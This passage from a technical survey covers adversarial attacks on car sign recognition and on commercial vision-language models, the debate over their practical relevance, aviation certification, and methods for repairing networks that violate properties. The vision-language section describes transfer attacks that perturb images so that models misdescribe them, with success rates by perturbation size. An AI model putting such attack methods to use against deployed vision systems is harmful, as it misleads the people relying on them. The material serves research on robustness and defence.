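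Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks because the original code had not been released. Their versions did about as well as the originals on academic networks, or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures. Three runs per set-up are too few to establish a low success rate for any one set-up, because an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But 84 failures across 28 set-ups are good evidence that these attacks do not generally work on these cars.

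The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Memory of signs already seen

One reason for the low success rate may be that some cars keep a detected sign in memory. Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. They kept the detection until they had passed the sign's position, while ordinary object tracking keeps one for about three seconds at most.

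If a car remembers the signs it has detected, it is harder to hide a real sign from it but easier to make it detect a fake one. For example, if the car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign and stickers hide the sign with a probability of 90% each time, the probability that the car misses it every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the car mistakes a poster for a stop sign with a probability of only 10% each time, the probability that it does so at least once in ten chances is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Successive video frames resemble each other, so real chances are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same.

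Success rates averaged over frames can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory across frames, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network's weights.

Memory cannot explain every failed attack, because the only car without a memory resisted all of them, and the only car that the stickers fooled has a memory. Differences between the manufacturers' networks and the public ones are another plausible cause, but the researchers could not check this because the manufacturers' systems are closed.

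### Perturbed images and vision-language models

Anyone can upload a picture to a commercial vision-language model, so an attacker doesn't need to print anything. But the weights are still secret, so the attack again has to transfer. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example, reports an attack that made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, start from a photograph x and an unrelated target image t, and solve

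maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is the image encoder of a public model such as CLIP, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two encodings. The researchers then ask a commercial model to describe the perturbed photograph. The attack succeeds if a language model judges the description similar enough to the target.

At each step, an earlier version of the attack compared one random crop of the photograph with one random crop of the target. Zhao and colleagues found that even heavily overlapping crops gave almost unrelated gradients, so successive steps changed the image in different directions. They averaged the gradients over ten crops and made several other improvements. At ε = 16/255, these changes raised the success rate on 100 image pairs from 40% to 60% for GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another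 test in the paper, apparently with the same settings, gives 69% for GPT-6 Astra, so differences of a few points mean little.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover small regions of an image with grey patches to find which regions most affect the model's answer, then concentrate the perturbation there. This takes 121 queries per image.

| Model | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
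|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% or less | 70% |

The newer GPT-6 models follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues' attacks succeeded at most 20% of the time at 4/255 and 44% to 51% of the time at 8/255. Recent models therefore still misdescribe perturbed images, but reliable attacks need perturbations larger than 8/255, the usual size in tests on CIFAR-10. The low success rates at 4/255 are weak evidence of robustness, because these attackers could not use the models' own gradients.

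The rates also depend on what counts as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required a similarity score of at least 0.3. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, the rates at 16/255 fell from 97% to 28% for GPT-5, from 85% to 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 70% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many successes were only loose matches to the target. The looser threshold is still reasonable, because three human raters agreed with the automatic scoring 93.7% of the time when they checked 300 descriptions from a version of the attack that never queries the commercial model. Neither measure counts descriptions that are wrong but do not resemble the target.

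Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. Both papers tested the same older attack, M-Attack, at 16/255. Its success rate fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The papers used different images and judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the Claude models.

Reasoning about an image does not reliably protect a model from adversarial perturbations. Zhao and colleagues fooled OpenAI's o3 with 98% of their adversarial images. In some cases o3's response mentioned suspicious visual artefacts but still described what the attack was designed to make it see.

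### The dispute over practical relevance

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to keep a change to the input invisible, and found none. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can spray the number plate so that it overexposes in photographs. A human reviewer can't read the overexposed plate either, but could easily read one altered to fool only a machine.

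They also argued that ordinary errors are easier for attackers to exploit. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this easier. As described earlier, adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. An attacker who picks test images at random would then need about 8 tries on average to find an error, instead of about 21.

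Larger changes that cause errors can be just as easy to find. Gilmer and colleagues drew a random line across MNIST digits and tested them on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. The digits remained readable, but the network misclassified them after a median of only six attempts.

Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented within the paper. In his view, test sets do not represent the conditions a system will face if attackers are present. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many networks, even if only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs cause it. The right choice of network therefore depends on how often attacks occur.

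For the two CIFAR-10 networks, suppose that an attacker perturbs a share p of the inputs and that the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. The adversarially trained network classifies 45.8% of them correctly. It has the higher overall accuracy if

87.3·(1 − p) + 45.8·p > 95.2·(1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 15%. For another defence, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%. These calculations treat all errors as equally costly. If errors under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones, adversarial training can be worthwhile at a lower p.

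Another reply is that misclassifying an image close to a correctly classified one reveals a defect, whether or not anyone exploits it. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason for research and direct their criticism at papers that cite security to justify studying small perturbations. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution might help with other problems, but that the best solutions so far have mostly optimised the toy measure directly and have not carried over.

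People who certify aircraft want worst-case claims for a different reason. They rely on a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A presentation in NASA's archive lists the "lack of guarantee on robustness" and on the absence of unintended functions among the obstacles to approving machine learning. Average accuracy cannot guarantee either. NASA (2024) described the evidence needed to assure machine-learned aircraft components.

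This is a good argument for worst-case claims but not for any particular norm. Certified accuracy at 8/255 contributes to security only if the attacker has a reason to stay within that limit, and someone attacking a road sign has none. For a safety case, the proof has to cover the variation the system will meet, such as sensor error or changes in light.

### Formal analysis in aviation certification

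In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint report on formal analysis as a proposed kind of evidence in aviation certification. They studied how formal methods could support learning assurance, the part of EASA's approach that covers how developers train and check a model.

Collins Aerospace (2023) presented formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key certification objectives. A means of compliance is one way to show that a product meets a requirement, so under this proposal applicants could offer a proof but would not have to. The project's test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of a part, like those Collins contributed to the verification competition. An error in such an estimate usually leaves more time to react than an error in collision avoidance.

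The Collins Aerospace slides also treat robustness more broadly than the verification literature usually does. They cover how a system responds near the boundary of its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. A proof that a prediction is stable around recorded inputs may not apply near that boundary.

EASA's next research project on approving machine learning built on these results. Its three test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions between drones, and inspecting aircraft from images. The project investigated whether training data are representative, what guarantees developers can give for new inputs, and how robust the models and learning algorithms are. EASA said the findings would support its work on new rules.

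In the meantime, EASA was applying its first two concept papers on AI to certification projects through special conditions, requirements that a regulator sets for a particular product when the general rules do not cover it. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

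The second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The framework covers technical robustness, explainability and human oversight, and its requirements depend on how much authority an AI system has and how much it affects safety.

### What records from use leave out

Records from systems in use could in principle show how often perturbations cause harm, but many failures would go unrecorded. If stickers prevent a car from detecting a stop sign, the sign won't appear on the car's display, but a driver who sees it will stop anyway and have nothing to report. Attacks that nobody can see are even less likely to be recorded, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened. This objection doesn't defeat Gilmer and colleagues' argument, which is based mainly on attackers having easier methods.

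Even when someone reports a failure, its cause may remain unknown. A blank display could result from a sticker, glare, a dirty lens or a software fault. Wang and colleagues chose the stickers, speed and weather themselves but still could not fully explain why most of their attacks failed. An investigator who arrives after a crash and doesn't have the camera's recorded images has much less information.

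Even with perfect reporting, failures on rare inputs are hard to rule out. If a system runs n times without a failure, and those runs are independent and typical of future use, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand successful drives past stop signs therefore support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. To support a limit of one failure per billion hours, a fleet would need about three billion hours without a failure, all with the same software. Like other statistical bounds, this one does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses.

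## Repairing a network that violates a property

When a verifier, a test or an accident reveals a counterexample, an engineer may want to correct the trained network without starting again. Training from scratch can take days, and the original data may be private or lost. A repair has to meet three demands:

- The repaired network satisfies the specification that the original violated.
- It behaves as before on unrelated inputs.
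- It also corrects similar failures that nobody listed.

These demands conflict, because a change broad enough to correct unlisted failures can also spoil correct answers.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The oldest approach feeds counterexamples back into training. According to Guidotti and colleagues, NeVer, the 2010 system by Pulina and Tacchella, could retrain on "abstract counterexamples". These are inputs that break the property in the verifier's simplified version of the network, though not necessarily in the network itself. NeVer 2.0 applies the same idea to deep networks, with external verifiers supplying the counterexamples:

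1. Run the verifier, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the training data with a correct output.
3. Train the network further and return to step 1.

Only step 1 provides a guarantee. Training lowers an average loss, so the network may still fail on the counterexample afterwards, or on a nearby input. Training can also change every weight, which invalidates earlier proofs of other properties. The loop may never end, and after a failed attempt the engineer can't tell whether no repair exists or a different learning rate would have worked. Guidotti and colleagues tested only pruning and verification, so their results don't show how often the loop succeeds.

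Further training can even increase a network's errors. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) took an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network that breaks rule 8 and trained it further on points sampled from regions that contained violations. The network was wrong at three of these points before the training and at 181 after 1,000 passes through the data.

### The smallest change to one layer

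Sotoudeh and Thakur's own method computes a repair directly. This is difficult because a weight in a ReLU network affects both the values that neurons pass on and which neurons are on. For example, the neuron h₁ = max(0, x₁ + w·x₂) with w = 1 outputs 0 at the input (−0.5, 0.4). Increasing w changes nothing until w passes 1.25, after which h₁ rises. With many neurons and many inputs, a solver has to consider a huge number of on-off patterns, and finding a repair is NP-hard even if only one layer may change. An earlier method of this kind ran for days and could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network.

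Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two roles by using two copies of the network:

1. Run the first copy on the input and record which neurons are on.
2. Run the second copy on the same input, but switch its neurons on or off as recorded. A neuron that is on passes its value along unchanged, even if the value is negative.
3. Use the second copy's output.

At first both copies have the same weights, so the output is the same as before. The repair then changes one layer of the second copy. The on-off pattern for each input stays fixed, which makes the output exactly linear in that layer's weights:

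N′(x) = N(x) + J·Δ.

Δ is the list of changes to the weights, and J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight at the input x. At (0.5, 0.4), for example, h₁ = 0.5 + 0.4w for every w, including w = −2, where h₁ = −0.3.

Requirements such as "the correct class has the highest score" are linear inequalities in the outputs, so they are also linear in Δ. The repair is therefore a linear program:

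minimise the size of Δ subject to A·(N(x) + J·Δ) ≤ b for every listed input x,

where A and b encode the requirement for that input. The size of Δ can be the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them. The solver either returns the smallest change to the chosen layer or proves that no change to that layer would work. The method also handles curved activation functions, by replacing each curve in the second copy with its tangent at the value recorded in the first.

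### A repair worked by hand

The two-input network used earlier to explain verifiers violates its property if its margin is

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The property requires m to be positive whenever x₁ is between −1 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 2. At (−1, 0), m is −0.1 and both hidden neurons are zero, so changing the output layer's weights on h₁ and h₂ has no effect there, and only changing the output bias can help. Raising the bias by 0.1 would bring m only to zero. Linear programs cannot express "strictly greater than", so an engineer would require m to be at least some small positive number, such as 0.05. The smallest repair then raises the bias by 0.15.

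If the engineer chooses the hidden layer instead, every entry of J is zero at this input, so the solver reports that no repair exists. This is true only while the on-off pattern is fixed. In an ordinary network, adding 1.2 to the input of h₁ would switch the neuron on and give m = 0.1.

The repair also changes predictions far from the failure. Both neurons are off wherever x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, so the margin changes from −0.1 to 0.05 throughout that wedge, which includes the point (−5, 0). If the rival class is correct there, the repair has created a new error. Even the smallest change to the weights that repairs a failure can change the network's predictions on infinitely many unrelated inputs.

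### From points to whole regions

A linear function that meets a linear requirement at every corner of a region bounded by flat sides meets it everywhere inside. The method can therefore repair infinitely many inputs at once:

1. Cut the region into the pieces on which the original network is linear.
2. List the corners of every piece.
3. Solve the linear program for those corners.

This works because the repair does not change the first copy, so the pieces stay the same. In the example, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂ cut the allowed inputs into three pieces with seven distinct corners. The margin is −0.1 at (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and positive at (1, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, 2). Raising the bias by 0.15 makes the margin at least 0.05 at all seven corners, so in this case the repair for one point also repairs the whole region.

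The solver has to check a shared corner once for each piece that meets there, because the repaired function can jump at the boundary. Suppose a repair adds 0.2 to the input of h₁ in the second copy only. h₁ then jumps from 0 to 0.2 as x₁ + x₂ passes zero. An arbitrarily small perturbation across this boundary can therefore change the margin by 0.2, which can't happen in an ordinary ReLU network because it has no such jumps.

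The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur could cut up only lines for large networks and two-dimensional slices for medium-sized ones.

### Results on images and collision avoidance

They repaired a version of the image classifier SqueezeNet that has 727,626 weights and sorts photographs into nine classes. It classified 93.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 unaltered photographs from a collection that image classifiers often get wrong. For seven of the ten layers they tried, the linear program found a repair to that layer that corrected all 752 photographs. It proved that no such repair existed for two layers and ran out of time on the remaining one.

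The best of these repairs lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small new dataset, also corrected the network's errors on all 752 difficult photographs, but it lowered accuracy by between 13.4 and 15.4 points. The comparison slightly favours the provable method, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same photographs on which they measured the drop in accuracy. Repairing that layer took eight and a half minutes, but trying all ten layers took more than four hours, longer than fine-tuning. The experiment could not test whether the repair corrected similar failures, because the difficult photographs had no common fault.

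Foggy digits do have a common fault. An MNIST network with 96.5% accuracy on clear digits classified only 19.5% of foggy ones correctly. Each specification required the network to assign the same class to every point on the straight line from a clear digit to its foggy copy. The linear program repaired the network on every line in every test. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on digits outside the specification.

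| Method | Loss on clear digits, 10 lines | Gain on foggy digits, 10 lines | Loss on clear digits, 100 lines | Gain on foggy digits, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, layer 2 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Provable repair, layer 3 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, faster learning rate | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning, slower learning rate | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 |

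With only ten lines, provable repair of layer 2 best balanced correcting foggy digits with preserving accuracy on clear ones. With 100 lines, the slower fine-tuning corrected many more unseen foggy digits and lost only slightly more accuracy on clear ones. It beat the repair of layer 3 on both measures. The advantages of provable repair in this test are that its guarantee covers every point on the lines and that it does not require finding a good learning rate.

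Rule 8 for the ACAS Xu network covers a five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices that contained violations. The rule accepts either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express that choice, so at each corner they required whichever of the two already had the better score. Changing the last layer was enough, and the repair took 21 seconds.

Outside the slices, the repaired network was right on 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples and on all 5,466 sampled points that the original had handled correctly. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the counterexamples but introduced errors on 650 of the correct points. The repair is impressive on all three demands, but the network still violates rule 8 on the remaining 290 counterexamples, and an engineer who wants it to satisfy the full rule has to run a verifier again.

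### Keeping the architecture or adding a patch

A network repaired this way needs both copies when it runs, which roughly doubles the computation, and ordinary software and verifiers are not built for such a design. In 2023 Tao and colleagues proposed APRNN, an architecture-preserving method that returns an ordinary network with new weights, possibly in several layers. Without a second copy, changing the weights can move the linear pieces. APRNN therefore adds constraints that keep each specified region inside a single piece of the repaired network, so that checking the region's corners is again enough. The user has to supply those corners, which is impractical for a box around a 784-pixel image because it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

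A guarantee for the specified inputs does not cover other inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, used APRNN to correct adversarial examples and report that it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by as much as 33.98%. They were comparing it with their own method, so they had less reason to tune APRNN well.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes REASSURE, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network. On the linear piece A that contains a failure, the patch adds a linear function c·x + d to the output. The method solves

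minimise H subject to |c·x + d| ≤ H and a·(f(x) + c·x + d) ≤ b for every x in A.

H is the largest change to the output on that piece, so REASSURE limits the change in behaviour directly, while Sotoudeh and Thakur limit the change in the weights. A second added network confines the patch to the area around the piece. REASSURE also avoids listing corners. For a box, a formula like the one in CROWN's last step gives the largest value of c·x + d, however many corners the box has. For other shapes, the method finds the worst case with a linear program inside the main one, then combines the two into one.

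### Searching for a repair

Search-based methods do not prove that the repaired network satisfies the property, so they can handle larger networks and other activation functions. They select some neurons or weights, try many changes to them, and score each change on failing and passing examples. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods. Arachne uses gradients to select weights that affect failing inputs more than passing ones, then evolves a population of candidate changes. CARE estimates how strongly each neuron causes the violation, then uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidates move towards the best solutions found so far.

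Sun and colleagues use Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, to select which neurons to change. A player's Shapley value is how much the player adds to the team's winnings on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the neurons are the players and an output score is the winnings. Computing exact values for a deep network is infeasible, so their method, SHARPEN, approximates them in one backward pass. It then draws random changes to the selected neurons from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best, and reshapes the distribution around them. This lets it learn which weights need to change together.

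In the worked example, both hidden neurons contribute nothing at (−1, 0), so ranking them by contribution would not reveal that the fault is in the output bias.

In the backdoor experiments, SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by an average of 98.73% on one network and 99.97% on another. On a larger network, it took about three minutes, while CARE took nearly eleven hours. But SHARPEN found the faulty neurons in these experiments by comparing the network with a clean copy from before the attack, and an owner who still had that copy could use it instead of repairing the network.

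SHARPEN also reduced the success of adversarial examples by 95.00% and 99.80% on two networks, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Sun and colleagues made the examples with the fast gradient sign method before the repair, then used some for repair and the rest for testing. They also counted an attack as successful only if the network chose the attacker's target class, so a different wrong answer counted as a success for the repair. They would have learned more by running a strong attack on the repaired network.

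*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and alters neurons' values while the network runs. It records how values flow through the network for ordinary and adversarial inputs, identifies the neurons whose influence differs most between the two, and modifies those neurons or switches them off. Acting on a single layer improved accuracy under attack by an average of about 55%, and switching off one neuron sometimes improved it by 20%.

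Switching off h₂ in the worked example would raise the margin at (1, 0) from −0.1 to 0.9. The margin at (−1, 0) would stay at −0.1, and the network would lose the only neuron that supports the rival class. Intervening on one neuron can therefore correct many failures but miss others and discard useful information.

### Fairness repair with a proof

Ma and colleagues combine training with a provable final step. Their method, ProF, starts from 100 people in the training data. For each person, it considers everyone who counts as similar under the chosen definition of fairness. It then works in two stages:

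1. Compute the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer over each group of similar people. Use gradient descent to narrow these ranges while keeping the ordinary loss low.
2. Change the last layer as little as possible, so that the bounds prove the same decision for everyone in a group. The solver chooses each group's decision, which makes this a mixed-integer program.

Loose bounds force a repair to make larger changes than necessary. In the small network used earlier to illustrate unfairness, the score is 1 − 0.1·(h₁ + h₂), and a score of at least 0 means a positive decision. Suppose the protected attribute varies from 0 to 8 and the other input from −1 to 1. Each hidden neuron can reach 14, so interval bounds allow a total of 28, although the true maximum is 16. To keep the score from going negative, a repair based on interval bounds has to shrink the weight from 0.1 to 1/28, or about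 0.036. With the exact maximum, shrinking it to 1/16 = 0.0625 would be enough. ProF's linear bounds limit the total to 19.6 and allow a weight of about 0.051.

All three repairs achieve fairness by giving everyone in this range a positive decision.

Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. On average, the original networks treated 9.22% of the selected people unfairly, meaning that someone similar got a different decision. ProF reduced this to zero in every case, and a separate exact check confirmed the result. The repair also carried over well to other people. Across the full datasets, the average fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, compared with 4.54% for CARE and 3.02% for the best rival. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.27 percentage points. The guarantee did not extend beyond the selected people, and programs that search for unfair decisions still found 5%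 to 16% as many as before the repair.

### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. In a study published in December 2025, You and colleagues compared 16 methods under the same conditions. They used five image classifiers, from a small network for MNIST to a 249-layer network for ImageNet. For each method, they used one set of images for repair, a second to choose the best version, and a third to measure the result. They ran each test three times.

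| What the method changes | Methods | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Test images newly misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data or the whole network | 6 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Selected layers | 2 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons | 8 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

These averages cover the 63 of 80 pairings of method and network that produced a usable result. In five of the other 17, the method reduced accuracy by more than 10%. All five involved methods that retrain the whole network, so leaving them out makes those methods look better than they are.

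Only 11 of the 63 repairs corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. The test images were not in the repair set, so the table measures the third demand. This helps explain the low rates, because ordinary misclassifications often have little in common. Rule violations and errors caused by a foggy lens have a clearer pattern for a repair to correct.

Many repairs corrected some errors but caused others. One method, Editable Training, corrected 36.49% of errors but caused new errors on 12.39% of test images. These figures appear to come from a network with 65.54% accuracy. If so, the corrected errors amount to about 12.6% of the images, nearly the same share as the new errors. Another method, GenMuNN, neither corrected errors nor caused new ones on four of the five networks.

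The repairs had other side effects. HUDD, which retrains on typical failures, made every network easier to attack. One layer-based method worsened a measure of fairness on a face dataset by 44.06%, while a neuron-based one improved it by 33.66%. No method did best on every measure. You et al. reduced the side effects by combining the outputs of the original and repaired networks, but this requires running both.

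Repair also worked less well on larger networks. Apricot, which adjusts a network using copies of it trained on parts of the data, corrected over 70% of errors on the MNIST network but only 2.62% on a ResNet-18-style network, and it ruined the ImageNet network. It took 227 hours on one CIFAR-10 network. Arachne corrected at most 0.34% of errors on ImageNet.

The study lists the methods of Sotoudeh and Thakur and of Tao and colleagues but does not test them. It tests REASSURE, but on only two of the five networks, because REASSURE needs three consecutive fully connected layers. The results are therefore good evidence that general-purpose repair is unreliable on large classifiers, but they show little about how provable methods would compare.

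### Writing the weights instead

If a task has an exact rule, an engineer can write a correct network instead of repairing a trained one. In *Spec2Weights*, a language model received a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture, and wrote a short Python program that sets every weight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 networks as correct on every input in a stated domain, taking about a minute or less for each. The table shows some of these networks.

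| Task | Weights | Inputs covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Counting hydrogen atoms in a molecule | 127 | Neutral molecules of six elements, within valence limits |
| Shortest paths | 177 | Graphs with edge lengths 1 to 5, for distances up to 4,096 |
| Routing network packets | 1,320 | All 2³² addresses |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | All dates from 1600 to 2399 |
| Checking a completed Sudoku | 177,878 | All 9⁸¹ filled grids |
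| Detecting check in chess | 194,618 | Boards with one white king and no adjacent kings |

The day-of-week network was off by one day for every date because the model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5. Changing the constant to 5 corrected every date, and the proof then succeeded. Such a repair is easy because each weight has a known purpose, which is rarely true in a trained network.

To test new tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 specifications with random details: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. A separate session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each. Of these first attempts, 25 were certified as exact. The five tax networks were not exact, but they were within 11 cents at every whole dollar of income up to $2 million. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30 tests, and 25 when it could think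 for longer and run its code.

Retraining would not always have been a substitute. Gradient descent on the same architecture learned the Sudoku rule perfectly, but even after 10.2 million examples it validated card numbers no better than guessing. Ordinary testing was also less reliable than proof. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 single-weight changes that made a network inexact.

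These proofs establish exact agreement with a rule, which is stronger than most properties that verifiers check. But the networks are small, none is a transformer, and outside the stated domain they can give wrong answers without warning. The shortest-path network, for instance, outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule on its own. They see a use for written networks in hardware that runs only networks, or in systems that combine learned and exact parts. The method cannot replace a photograph classifier, because nobody has an exact rule for classifying photographs.
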